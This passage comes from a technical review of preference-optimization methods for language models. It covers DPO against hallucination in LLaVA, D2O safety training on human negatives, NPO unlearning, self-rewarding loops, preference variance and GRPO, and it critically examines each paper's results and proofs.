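Yang and colleagues tested the method on two LLaVA-1.5 models with 4,800 examples. The table gives results on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images. The hallucination rate is the percentage of descriptions with invented content, and coverage is the percentage of objects in the images that the descriptions mention.

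| Training | 7B: hallucination rate | 7B: coverage | 13B: hallucination rate | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Some of the improvement comes from the extra training on good descriptions, but fine-tuning also made the DPO stage more effective. DPO cut the smaller model's hallucination rate by 35% without fine-tuning and by 50% after it. For the larger model, the reductions were 14% and 40%.

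The researchers also measured how far each stage moved the smaller model, using the average KL divergence per token, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Plain DPO moved it by 0.039, which they take as evidence that the penalty held it back. Fine-tuning moved it by 0.276, and the DPO stage that followed moved it by only 0.025 but achieved more than plain DPO. Plain DPO's small shift therefore cannot explain why it did worse.

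The final models hallucinate less partly because their descriptions cover less of the image. Coverage fell by 3.7 points on the smaller model, and Yang and colleagues describe the models as slightly conservative, leaving out ambiguous details. The DPO stage also needed two additions to the loss. The first trains the model to assign a lower probability to a good description when part of the image is hidden, and the second penalizes drops in the probability of the positives. Without the first, 15.7% of the smaller model's descriptions got stuck in repetition, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

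The closest competitor was RLAIF-V, which samples both responses from the policy and has another model choose between them. With 16,000 examples, it reached a hallucination rate of 16.2% on the smaller model. In their abstract, Yang and colleagues claim an additional reduction of 13.26%, which is the difference between two relative reductions, 66.6% and 53.3%. The rates themselves differ by 4.6 points. RLAIF-V had a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, a smaller test with 96 images, at 38% against 45%. The two methods used different judges and different amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't show whether it is better to sample positives from the policy or to train the policy towards positives from an expert.

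## Training with human negatives and self-generated positives

Choosing the best of several samples requires a judge, and training towards expert answers requires an expert, but safety datasets often provide neither. People have marked harmful answers in these datasets, but the answers they preferred may be little better. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, therefore keep only the human negatives and use the model to generate the positives. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), made a small model much less harmful, although fresh sampling contributed little to the improvement.

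### Positives that are barely better than negatives

Duan and colleagues examined two public datasets of safety comparisons, Anthropic's HH and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge, and it picked the positive answer in only 54% of HH pairs and 56% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, both answers were unsafe in 47% of pairs and both were safe in 16%, so only 37% paired a safe answer with an unsafe one.

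A toxicity classifier flagged 33.88% of the positives in one dataset and 8.03% in the other. The higher figure is listed under HH in the paper's table but attributed to PKU-SafeRLHF in its text. The text is probably right, because the same classifier flagged 40.71% of all PKU-SafeRLHF responses. If it had flagged only 8.03% of the positives, it would have had to flag about 73% of the negatives, but it flagged only 46.65% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe. The 46.65% figure also suggests that the negatives contain errors or that the classifier misses many unsafe responses.

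Duan and colleagues see two dangers in such pairs. If the positive response is toxic, DPO raises its probability. If the two responses are nearly equally harmless, the pair can "invalidate" the weight in the DPO gradient, and a model degenerates without that weight.

The argument about the weight is only partly right. When two responses are nearly identical, the direction term almost disappears, but the weight stays near one half. Margins of −0.1 and 0.1, for example, give weights of 0.525 and 0.475. The weight therefore no longer separates pairs the policy has learned from pairs it hasn't. Two answers can also be equally harmful but worded quite differently, and training can then raise their margin as far as any other pair's. The degeneration that Duan and colleagues cite, the repeated "when" in the experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, came from removing the weight altogether.

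The reasons for discarding the positives are therefore that they can be toxic and that labels can be wrong. Duan and colleagues add that people find it easier to notice harm than to agree on what a good answer is. Any harmful response can serve as a negative, but a positive has to be free of harm throughout.

### Pushing down negatives alone

Without the positive's term, the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\log\big(1+\rho^{\beta}\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

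which only lowers the probability of the negative. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, arrived at the same loss, multiplied by 2/β, for *unlearning*, the removal of particular information such as private or copyrighted text from a trained model. They call it NPO.

The usual method before NPO was gradient ascent, which lowers the log-probability of the text to be forgotten, giving its gradient a constant weight of 1. NPO multiplies the same gradient by 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β). This weight also starts at 1, but at β = 0.1 it is 0.54 once the log-probability has fallen by 10, 0.24 after a fall of 20, and 0.013 after a fall of 50.

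Gradient ascent needs a way to slow down like this because its gradient stays large even when the text is improbable, so each step keeps moving the parameters by a similar amount long after the model has stopped producing the text. For logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Late in NPO training, each doubling of the steps therefore adds about the same distance.

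They tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which Llama-2-7B-chat first learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. A model passes if a statistical test cannot distinguish its behaviour on the forgotten questions from that of a model trained without those authors. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only variants of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's other abilities. A retain loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the data that the model should remember, so the most successful version did train on positives, though for different prompts than the negatives.

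A smaller weight slows the damage but does not determine which responses gain the lost probability. In the earlier example with four answers, if the first step only pushes down the bad answer B, A gains 74% of the probability that B loses and D gains 26%. D's share was 14% when A was the positive. If A were a paraphrase of B, a negatives-only loss would move most of the lost probability to the paraphrase.

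Something similar happens in unlearning. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make a model forget that an invented author writes in English "to reach a global audience". The probability measure for the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then answered, "She mainly writes in English." Gradient ascent on the same benchmark reduced another answer to repetitions of the word "always". Both outcomes looked like forgetting on the standard metrics.

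### Later work on negatives-only training

Li and colleagues address the paraphrases by sampling the model's own confident answers and adding them as further negatives. D2O does the reverse and uses the model's answers as positives. The two choices are compatible because the model's answer to a question it should forget probably contains the forgotten fact, whereas its answer to a harmful request may well be acceptable if it has been prompted to behave well. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, both NPO and the method with added negatives brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, fell from 58% to 44% under NPO and to 54% with the added negatives.

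Other papers also report that NPO harms abilities it should leave alone:

- *IMU* (2025) found that accuracy on the forgotten data soon levelled off at about 2.4%, while the model's utility kept falling, from 92.01% to 85.89%.
- *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) measured a drop in MMLU from 58.5 to 43.7. It points out that a model can reduce ρ by raising the scores of unrelated tokens. Its further claim that NPO's loss grows without bound, as in gradient ascent, is mistaken, since the loss approaches zero as ρ does.
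- *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that NPO forgets less strongly than gradient ascent but does less damage, and that a small β removes much of this advantage because the weight then hardly changes.

Dropping the reference policy gives mixed results. SimNPO replaces NPO's ratio with the average log-probability per token. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO drift from the original model and lose much of their utility. In Li and colleagues' TOFU tests, however, SimNPO kept almost all utility but forgot much less than NPO. The balance between forgetting and utility probably depends on the task and settings.

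Some evidence favours training on negatives alone. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) probed NPO at successive checkpoints and found signs that it shapes a stable target, even though the data do not specify one.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, explain when reused negatives prevent training from settling. They assume fixed data, and fixed coefficients for how strongly each example pulls or pushes. Let q/p be the total push from negatives divided by the total pull from positives. If this ratio is below 1, training can settle at

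$$m_+ + \frac{q/p}{1-q/p}\,(m_+ - m_-)$$

where m₊ is the point that the positives alone would lead to and m₋ is the average of the negatives. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the first makes up 80% of the positives and 40% of the negatives. At a ratio of 0.25, the policy settles on giving the first answer a probability of 93%. At 0.5 the formula gives 120%, which is impossible, so the policy moves towards certainty without ever settling. At a ratio of 1 it drifts unless positives and negatives have the same average, and above 1 no stable point exists.

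In DPO, the two responses in a pair share one coefficient, so the ratio of their coefficients is 1 and only the shrinking weight slows the drift. With negatives alone, nothing reverses the drift. Huo and colleagues propose keeping a negative's coefficient fixed until the response becomes sufficiently improbable, then shrinking it exponentially. NPO's weight has a similar exponential tail, but it starts to shrink immediately and depends on how far the response's probability has fallen relative to the reference policy.

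A more direct remedy is to supply positive examples. Zhang and colleagues used "I don't know" as the positive, but models trained this way tended to answer common-sense questions with "I don't know" too. *CiPO* (2026), a method for models that reason before answering, uses a counterfactual answer as the positive and the model's output from the previous iteration as the negative.

### The D2O loss

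D2O compares one human negative, y⁻, with the average of K answers, y₁ to y_K, that the model has generated:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma(M), \qquad M = \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{r^-}(y_i\mid x)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{r^+}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The coefficient α plays the same role for the negative as β does for the positives. The negative and the self-generated answers also have separate reference policies. The one for the self-generated answers, π_{r⁻}, should be relatively harmful, such as the original model, and the one for the negative, π_{r⁺}, should be less harmful, such as the policy from the previous epoch.

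Using a more recent policy as the reference for the negative keeps the weight higher. Suppose training has already lowered the negative's log-probability by 20. With α = 0.1, this drop adds 2 to M if the reference is the original model, but nothing if the reference is a policy that already includes the drop. With the newer reference, training therefore continues to push the negative down. The main experiments, however, used the original model for both references, which saves memory.

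Those experiments trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, in four steps:

1. Duan and colleagues took 14,016 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one human-labelled negative.
2. Alpaca answered every prompt 11 times. Each time the prompt included a different instruction, such as to avoid illegal or racist content, or to write something suitable for children. This produced 154,176 positives.
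3. Training ran for 200 warm-up steps on these answers, paired with the original prompts without the instructions.
4. The policy then generated new answers at increasingly long intervals, at steps that were powers of two. Each time, two new answers per negative replaced old ones.

The positives therefore come from policies at different stages of training, mostly the original policy. No judge checks whether the instructions made the positives less harmful than the human negatives.

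### What averaging changes

The gradient has the same two factors as in DPO:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sigma(-M)\Big(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_i\mid x) - \alpha\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\Big)\Big)$$

One harmful answer among 11 positives contributes only an eleventh of the gradient term that makes the positives more likely. Duan and colleagues attribute the method's stability to this averaging. But if α equals β and both references are the initial policy, ordinary DPO on 11 separate pairs would start with the same gradient, because every sigmoid weight is then one half.

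The DPO and D2O losses differ once the positives' margins have spread out. Suppose two positives would have separate margins of 3 and −1. DPO gives them weights of 0.05 and 0.73, so it concentrates on the second, which the policy has made less likely. D2O uses the average margin of 1 and gives both a weight of 0.27. If the second positive is harmful and resembles the negative, training probably lowered its probability along with the negative's. DPO then puts more weight on restoring it, while D2O does not. If the second positive is good but difficult, D2O's equal weights are a disadvantage.

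Duan and colleagues also present a theorem comparing D2O with DPO. Under the theorem, with α = β and one reference policy, D2O learns a preference between whole distributions, and the probability it assigns to preferring the policy over the negatives is at least the average of DPO's probabilities for individual pairs. The proof applies Jensen's inequality to the sigmoid, which requires the sigmoid to be concave, but it is concave only for margins of zero or more. With margins of −4 and 0, the sigmoid of the average is 0.12 and the average of the two sigmoids is 0.26, so the inequality is reversed.

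A closely related result does hold for all margins. The log-sigmoid is concave everywhere, so for a given policy, D2O's loss is never higher than the average DPO loss on the same responses. This does not imply that minimising D2O's loss produces a better policy, which only experiments can show.

### Where the improvement came from

The table gives the main results for Alpaca-7B, followed by versions of D2O with one component removed. One reward model scored harmfulness (lower is better) and another scored helpfulness (higher is better). The win rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to Alpaca's when instructed to put harmlessness first.

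| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on negatives | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1 |
| DPO, 14,016 human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4 |
| DPO, full human dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8 |
| D2O without online sampling | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.8 |
| D2O without averaging | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4 |
| D2O without self-generated answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3 |
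| D2O without instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8 |

D2O scored better on harmfulness than DPO trained on the full dataset, which has about 20 times as many human-labelled pairs. The negatives and the self-generated positives both contributed. Training on negatives alone brought harmfulness down to −0.91, and plain fine-tuning on the positives brought it down to −1.44. That fine-tuning also cut the MMLU score from 38.6 to 27.0, while D2O left it unchanged. The harmfulness scores warrant some caution because the reward model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels and matched only 70% of the labels in the test set.

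The instructions had the largest effect. Without them, the model was hardly less harmful than before training, and more harmful than with no positives. The gradient helps explain why. Like the negatives in SPIN's first step, positives sampled from the current policy without instructions contribute a gradient that averages to almost zero. Once the policy has changed, training on the stored answers pulls it back towards the model that generated them. This prevents collapse but also preserves that model's harmful answers. With instructions, the positives show how Alpaca responds when instructed to behave well, and training teaches it to respond that way without the instructions.

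Refreshing the positives during training, by contrast, improved the harmfulness score by only 0.06. Duan and colleagues say they generated most of the answers beforehand because sampling online took so much time. With 14,016 prompts, a batch size of 32 and a single epoch, training takes about 438 steps. After the warm-up, a schedule based on powers of two allows at most eight rounds of sampling. A fixed interval of 32 steps, which allows about as many, gave a harmfulness score of −4.20. The ablation therefore compares entirely old positives with mostly old ones. It shows that old positives were enough for most of the gain, but not what frequent resampling would do.

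Timing had a larger effect when it determined whether any positives were present. Another variant trained only on negatives for the first 200 steps, with no weight to limit them, and then added self-generated positives. Harmfulness ended at −0.54, so the later positives did not make up for the poor start.

The effect of averaging is less certain than it appears from the table. "Without averaging" means ordinary DPO on the same responses, which scored 1.30 points worse than D2O, but the DPO run lasted three epochs and the D2O run only one. Another variant, which averaged the separate DPO losses for each prompt instead of the margins, scored −3.39. This variant has essentially the same objective as ordinary DPO, so roughly a third of the 1.30-point difference may come from other parts of the set-up.

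Averaging also seems to reduce helpfulness. D2O lowered it from −11.86 to −13.17, whereas DPO on the same responses left it almost unchanged at −11.88. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this loss, calling it an "alignment tax". When they used a slowly updated average of the policy as the reference for the negatives, helpfulness partly recovered, to −12.43, but harmfulness rose to −3.90.

The number of self-generated answers, K, affected helpfulness more than harmfulness. Even with K = 1, D2O was less harmful than DPO trained on the same number of human pairs, but its helpfulness was poor. Both scores improved with K and were best at K = 9, where D2O beat DPO trained on the full dataset on both. If the answers are independent, averaging nine of them cuts the random variation in their gradient to a third, and going from nine to eleven reduces what remains by only about a tenth. Each extra answer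 also has to be generated and processed in training, so Duan and colleagues list the added computation among the method's limitations.

The method's effect depends on how well the starting model follows the instructions and how much it still has to learn. D2O lowered the harmfulness of Qwen2-1.5B, a smaller model, from 5.61 to −3.81, while DPO on human pairs lowered it only to 4.30. Phi-3-mini, which had already had preference training, barely changed with D2O, from −14.93 to −15.13, and plain fine-tuning on its self-generated answers did slightly better, at −15.50. When Phi-3-mini corrected its own answers and GPT-4o selected the best as positives, harmfulness fell only slightly further, to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

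## When positives and negatives from one policy become alike

The negatives in D2O are answers that people have marked as harmful, so they stay bad however much the model improves. When one policy generates both responses, the negatives also change as it improves. Resampling still supplies new pairs, but the two responses in each pair may become more and more alike, until the direction term of the gradient nearly cancels.

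### The self-rewarding loop

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to each prompt and grades them itself. DPO then trains it on pairs of its best-graded and worst-graded answers, and the new model repeats the process on new prompts.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang and colleagues ran this loop for four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning it on 5,000 good answers and 1,871 examples of grading. The model scored each answer out of five. Over the four rounds, the quality gap between positives and negatives, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of what it had been, and the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the two rose. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on learning from dissatisfied users, calls this convergence a critical limitation of self-improving models.

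Wang and colleagues attribute the convergence to a loss of diversity, since reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs more uniform. The model's grading may also have contributed. They note that improved models' answers tend to get consistently high scores, and if most answers get five points, the model can't pick out the worst. The gap between the answers it chose as best and worst would then shrink even if its answers still varied in quality.

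Similar wording weakens the gradient of each pair. Unreliable grades also shrink the overall update, because they make the gradients of different pairs cancel. Suppose the judge labels a pair correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent of the wording. At the start of a round every weight is one half, so wrong labels cancel right ones and the expected update is 2q − 1 times its size with perfect labels. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and the quality gap falls from 1.8 to 0.2, q falls from 0.86 to 0.55. The expected update then falls to about a seventh of what it was, even if the wording of the responses differs as much as before.

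The model kept learning as the gap shrank, though its progress slowed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4o judge preferred the starting model's answers to those of an earlier GPT-4 model 6.0% of the time. This win rate rose to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after successive rounds of training. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the score rose from 6.3 to 9.4 over three rounds, then fell to 8.8 in the fourth, a drop within the margin of error.

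### How far the theorem goes

Wang and colleagues explain the slowdown with their bound on the direction term, C‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the two responses. C is the fastest rate at which the log-probability gradient changes along the straight line between h⁺ and h⁻. Continuity makes C finite for any single pair, but C could still grow as the responses converge.

The proof also treats text as continuous. It assumes a one-to-one correspondence between responses and points in the representation space, then changes variables from one to the other. This requires a derivative with respect to the text, which does not exist because responses are sequences of discrete tokens. The representations also depend on the parameters being trained, but the proof omits this dependence when it differentiates.

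Even if the theorem holds, cosine similarity is only a proxy for the distance it uses. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, but are 2 units apart. Wang and colleagues plot the similarity and the quality gap over the rounds, but not the length of the gradient. Their basic claim is still plausible, because whatever two responses have in common cancels in the direction term, and close paraphrases have a lot in common.

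### Older negatives and newer positives

Temporal Self-Rewarding, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, takes the two responses from different stages of training. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model grades them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the positive. The negative is the initial model's worst answer, unless the current model has written one with an equal or lower grade.
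3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model.
4. The temporary model writes seven more answers. If the current model grades the best of them above the existing positive, it becomes the new positive.
5. DPO starts again from the current model, using the updated pairs, and produces the model for the next round.

Each round therefore involves two DPO runs, and Wang and colleagues compare two rounds of this method with four rounds of plain self-rewarding. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B after the last round. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

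| Training | Rounds | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 5.96 | 8.73 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning on its own best answers | 4 | 5.59 | 6.63 | 4.5 |
| SPIN | 4 | 6.83 | 8.93 | 4.7 |
| SPIN, with its worst answer as negative | 4 | 7.20 | 9.82 | 4.7 |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69 | 19.92 | 8.8 |
| Self-rewarding with older negatives | 4 | 29.06 | 25.73 | 13.4 |
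| Temporal Self-Rewarding | 2 | 29.44 | 27.94 | 14.6 |

SPIN barely improved on the starting model and did worse on Arena-Hard. Plain self-rewarding did much better, even though the quality gap between its positives and negatives shrank. So in this set-up, using fixed positives hurt performance more than letting positives and negatives become alike.

Older negatives account for nearly all of the gain over plain self-rewarding. Without the temporary model, they raised the win rate by 9.4 points, compared with 9.8 for the full method. The advantage also grew with each round, which fits the explanation. It was 0.6 points in the first round, where the current model is the initial model and the only change is a larger choice of negatives. It rose to 4.0 points in the second round and 10.1 in the third.

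But better grading had a similar effect. Plain self-rewarding reached a win rate of 28.94% when grades from Auto-J, a separate judge model with 13 billion parameters, replaced the model's own. Unreliable labels may have lowered the win rate about as much as similar responses did. The two remedies together reached 35.40%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 26.61% to 19.87% in the second round. Much of that last improvement therefore came from longer answers.

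Results on other models were uneven. On Qwen2.5-7B, Temporal Self-Rewarding raised the final win rate from 18.14% to 35.90%. On Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was only 0.75 points, and plain self-rewarding was still improving after four rounds. On a 3B Llama model, the win rate more than doubled, from 3.42% to 8.20%, but the length-controlled win rate barely changed.

A large positive margin weakens the gradient because it makes the weight small. Wang and colleagues argue the opposite, that their method keeps the gradient strong by keeping the margin large and positive. Both methods reset the reference policy each round, so every pair starts the round with a margin of zero. Older negatives can help by making the direction term larger, but they also make pairs easier to tell apart, and such pairs reach a large margin sooner.

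The remedy has another drawback, which it shares with T-SPIN's use of initial-model answers. An improved policy rarely writes answers as bad as the initial model's, so lowering the probability of those answers does little to correct the mistakes the policy still makes. The method also depends on self-rewarding improving the model at least slightly. Otherwise, the temporary model's answers would be no better than the current model's, and the initial model's answers would be no worse.

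### Prompts with low preference variance

Some prompts produce similar pairs from the first round. Asked "Are you an AI assistant?", a model gives slight variations on yes, but asked how to hack a computer, it may refuse or comply. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this difference with the *preference variance* of a prompt,

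$$\text{PVar}(x) = \text{Var}\big(\sigma(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j))\big), \qquad y_i, y_j \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

where r is a reward. Since the order of the two responses is random, the average preference probability is one half. The variance is therefore zero if every pair is a toss-up, and it cannot exceed 0.25.

Preference variance depends on all the sampled responses, not just the best and worst. If five responses score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, the estimated variance is 0.09. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 0.13, although the largest score gap is 4 in both cases.

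Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. The constant grows with β, the maximum response length and the sensitivity of the model's token scores to its parameters. When a pair's preference probability is near one half, its two orderings have nearly the same weight, so their contributions to the gradient almost cancel. If the variance is small, few pairs have probabilities far from one half, and Chebyshev's inequality limits how many.

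This proof covers unlabelled pairs. It averages over two random responses from the policy, with the policy's implicit reward as r. At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, so the variance is zero and the theorem gives an expected gradient of zero. The expected gradient is zero if the pairs are labelled at random, but usually not if they are judged.

A similar bound does hold for judged pairs if the labels are noisy. Suppose the judge prefers response a to response b with probability p\*, the policy's implicit rewards give a probability of p, and the two log-probability gradients are g_a and g_b. Averaging over the two possible labels gives an expected gradient of

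$$-\beta\,(p^* - p)\,(g_a - g_b)$$

At the start of training, p is one half, so if no log-probability gradient is longer than M, the expected gradient for the prompt is at most 2βM times the standard deviation of p\*. Prompts on which the judge is nearly indifferent therefore give small updates at this stage, because the bound depends on the variance of the judge's preferences.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the response that a reward model scored highest was always labelled the positive, even if it was only slightly ahead. A pair with nearly equal scores can still have a large gradient if the responses are worded differently. In that case, low preference variance indicates that the label carries little information, not that the gradient is small.

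Their second theorem is meant to justify measuring the variance once, before training, with an external reward model. One of the error terms it adds to the variance is twice the largest difference, on any response, between the reward model's score and the policy's implicit reward. A difference of 0.125 already makes this term as large as the highest possible variance, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for real models, and the case for selecting prompts by preference variance depends on the experiments.

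Guo and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, then trained separate models on the highest-variance half of the prompts, the lowest-variance half and a random half. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations.

| Model and prompts | Length-controlled AlpacaEval: top, random, bottom | Arena-Hard: top, random, bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2, 34.9, 34.8 | 32.2, 31.0, 30.7 |
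| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2, 33.6, 32.9 | 30.0, 28.8, 29.2 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2, 31.0, 30.1 | 19.6, 17.7, 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5, 29.1, 28.2 | 20.4, 18.0, 16.7 |

The standard errors are one to two points, so most of the individual differences could be chance, but the high-variance half gave better results in every comparison. Training on the low-variance half of UltraFeedback still raised the Llama model's length-controlled win rate by 10.0 points from its pre-DPO level of 24.8%, compared with 11.4 points for the high-variance half, so the gradients on low-variance prompts cannot have vanished.

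### Groups with equal rewards

GRPO, a group-based reinforcement learning method, weights each response by its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward gradient, however different the responses are.

On difficult problems, a group of responses often contains no success. If the policy succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, a group of K responses contains no success with probability (1 − p)^K. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculate in *I-SDPO* that with a success rate of 0.1 and 16 samples, about 18.5% of groups contain no success. The share falls to 2.8% at a success rate of 0.2 and 0.33% at 0.3.

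Many more groups can lack a training signal than the average success rate suggests. If the policy never solves half the problems and solves the rest 20% of the time, its average is again 0.1, but about 51% of groups contain no correct response. Groups in which every response is correct also give no signal, and they become more common as the policy improves.

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt and measured the share of samples in groups whose responses all received the same reward. This share rose from about 60% to over 80% during training. If all problems were equally easy, the policy would need a success rate of about 97% to produce a share of 80%, so the data probably included many problems that the policy almost always solved and others that it almost never solved.

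DPO has the same problem with a verifier, because a group whose responses all get the same reward provides no preference pair. Reward models seldom give exactly equal scores, so DPO with a reward model treats even a trivial difference as a preference. The usual version of GRPO does something similar because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so two responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 1.

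One remedy, known as dynamic sampling in the GRPO variant DAPO, is to keep sampling until the group contains both a success and a failure. Xu and Ding show that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses on average, where p is the success rate. The average is 3 when p is 0.5, about 10 when p is 0.1 and about 100 when p is 0.01, so problems that the policy rarely solves or rarely fails need the most responses.

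Xu and Ding instead compare each response with a running estimate of the policy's success rate on that prompt, so they need only one response per prompt. With the same number of responses per batch, their method averaged 56.0% accuracy on five competition benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. The gain was larger for a majority vote over 32 answers, where accuracy rose from 60.4% to 63.8%. GRPO therefore learned almost as much, as measured by average accuracy, even though most of its samples gave it no signal. Many of those samples probably came from problems where the policy had little left to learn.

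When every attempt at a problem fails, Zhang and colleagues give the correct solution to a slowly updated copy of the model. The copy then predicts each token of the failed attempts, and they train the policy to match those predictions, which gives it a gradient without a successful sample. Average accuracy on four sets of science questions was 70.31%, compared with 56.67% for GRPO. The method needs a known solution for each problem, which self-rewarding training does not have.

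### More samples, filtering and noise

Sampling more responses helps most when good ones are rare but not extremely rare. At a success rate of 0.1, doubling the group from 16 to 32 responses cuts the share of groups with no success from 18.5% to 3.4%. At 0.01, the share falls only from 85% to 72%.

Drawing more samples cannot make up for a large loss of diversity. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is about 2.7 standard deviations for seven responses and 6.5 for a thousand. If the spread of scores had fallen ninefold, a thousand samples would recover only a small part of the original gap. If the judge is unreliable, a larger pool also contains more responses whose extreme scores are errors.

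Filtering by quality gap removes pairs whose labels are close to arbitrary, but it doesn't create better pairs. Guo and colleagues compared training on the half of prompts with the largest quality gaps and on the half with the highest preference variance, using three reward models and two datasets. The high-variance half gave a higher win rate in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.0 points. They say this advantage grew with the smallest reward model, but on one dataset that model showed the least advantage, at 1.0 point, and on the other its advantage was about average.

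Guo and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback's original pairs for only the 10% of prompts with the highest variance. The win rate was 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for all the pairs. That difference is well within the error, so it is safer to conclude that a tenth of the pairs worked about as well as all of them. A random tenth might have done nearly as well, but they report no such comparison.

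Another option is to train on the size of the quality gap, so that a near tie is no longer treated as a full preference. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of self-rewarding training that does this, using a response's log-probability under the current policy as the reward. Training on the gap avoids arbitrary labels, but this reward favours what the policy already tends to write. If β is 1 and each round reaches the exact optimum for that reward, each round squares every probability and renormalises. Two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would then have 0.69 and 0.31 after one round, and 0.84 and 0.16 after two. Outputs would become less varied even faster. Theoretical work on repeated sampling finds related forms of collapse.

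Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) found that SPIN stagnated, so they added noise to it in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*. After SPIN's first iteration on Zephyr-7B, successive versions of the model generated answers with almost the same distribution of log-probabilities. Those answers were still far from the dataset's, so the positives and negatives had not become alike.

They attribute the stagnation to a large initial margin that leaves little loss to reduce. But they plot the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, which differs from SPIN's margin. SPIN's margin is zero at the start of every iteration, though it can become large later in the iteration, and the noise may help then.

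The noise has an average of zero and changes the reference policy's token scores on the negative answer. A small trainable layer sets its variance to reduce the margin. Because the noise also raises the scores of competing tokens, it lowers the expected log-probability of a token, by at most s²/2 for a standard deviation of s. At s = 0.3, the expected log-probability of a 200-token answer falls by at most 9. With β = 0.1, the margin falls by at most 0.9, which can raise a weight of 0.5 to 0.71.

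Noise in the reference policy affects only the weight, not the direction term, so the method may relieve saturation but cannot help when positives and negatives have become alike.

Yang and colleagues also let a stronger model decide which answer in each pair is better, because GPT-4o-mini judged about 30% of SPIN's generated answers to be at least as good as the dataset's. One prompt asked for a review of a recent clothing purchase. In the dataset's answer, the respondent said it could not buy clothes, while the model wrote a detailed review of a blouse. After relabelling, some positives come from the policy and the labels are probably more accurate. On Zephyr-7B, GPT-4 preferred the full method's answers to the baseline's, with wins exceeding losses by 29.4 percentage points. That margin reflects both the relabelling and the noise, so it does not show how much the noise contributed.

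## What theory shows about the choice of sampling distribution

People make three claims for drawing training responses from the current policy: that training reaches the best policy in fewer gradient steps, that it needs fewer labels for the same accuracy, and that the gradient does not vanish while the policy can still improve. A sampler can reduce the number of steps without reducing the number of labels, and a large gradient may only reflect noise. Theorems support the first two claims under strong assumptions. None of the results below proves that the gradient stays large, and most of them concern pairs in which the policy generates both responses, not just the positive one.

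### Fewer steps to the optimum

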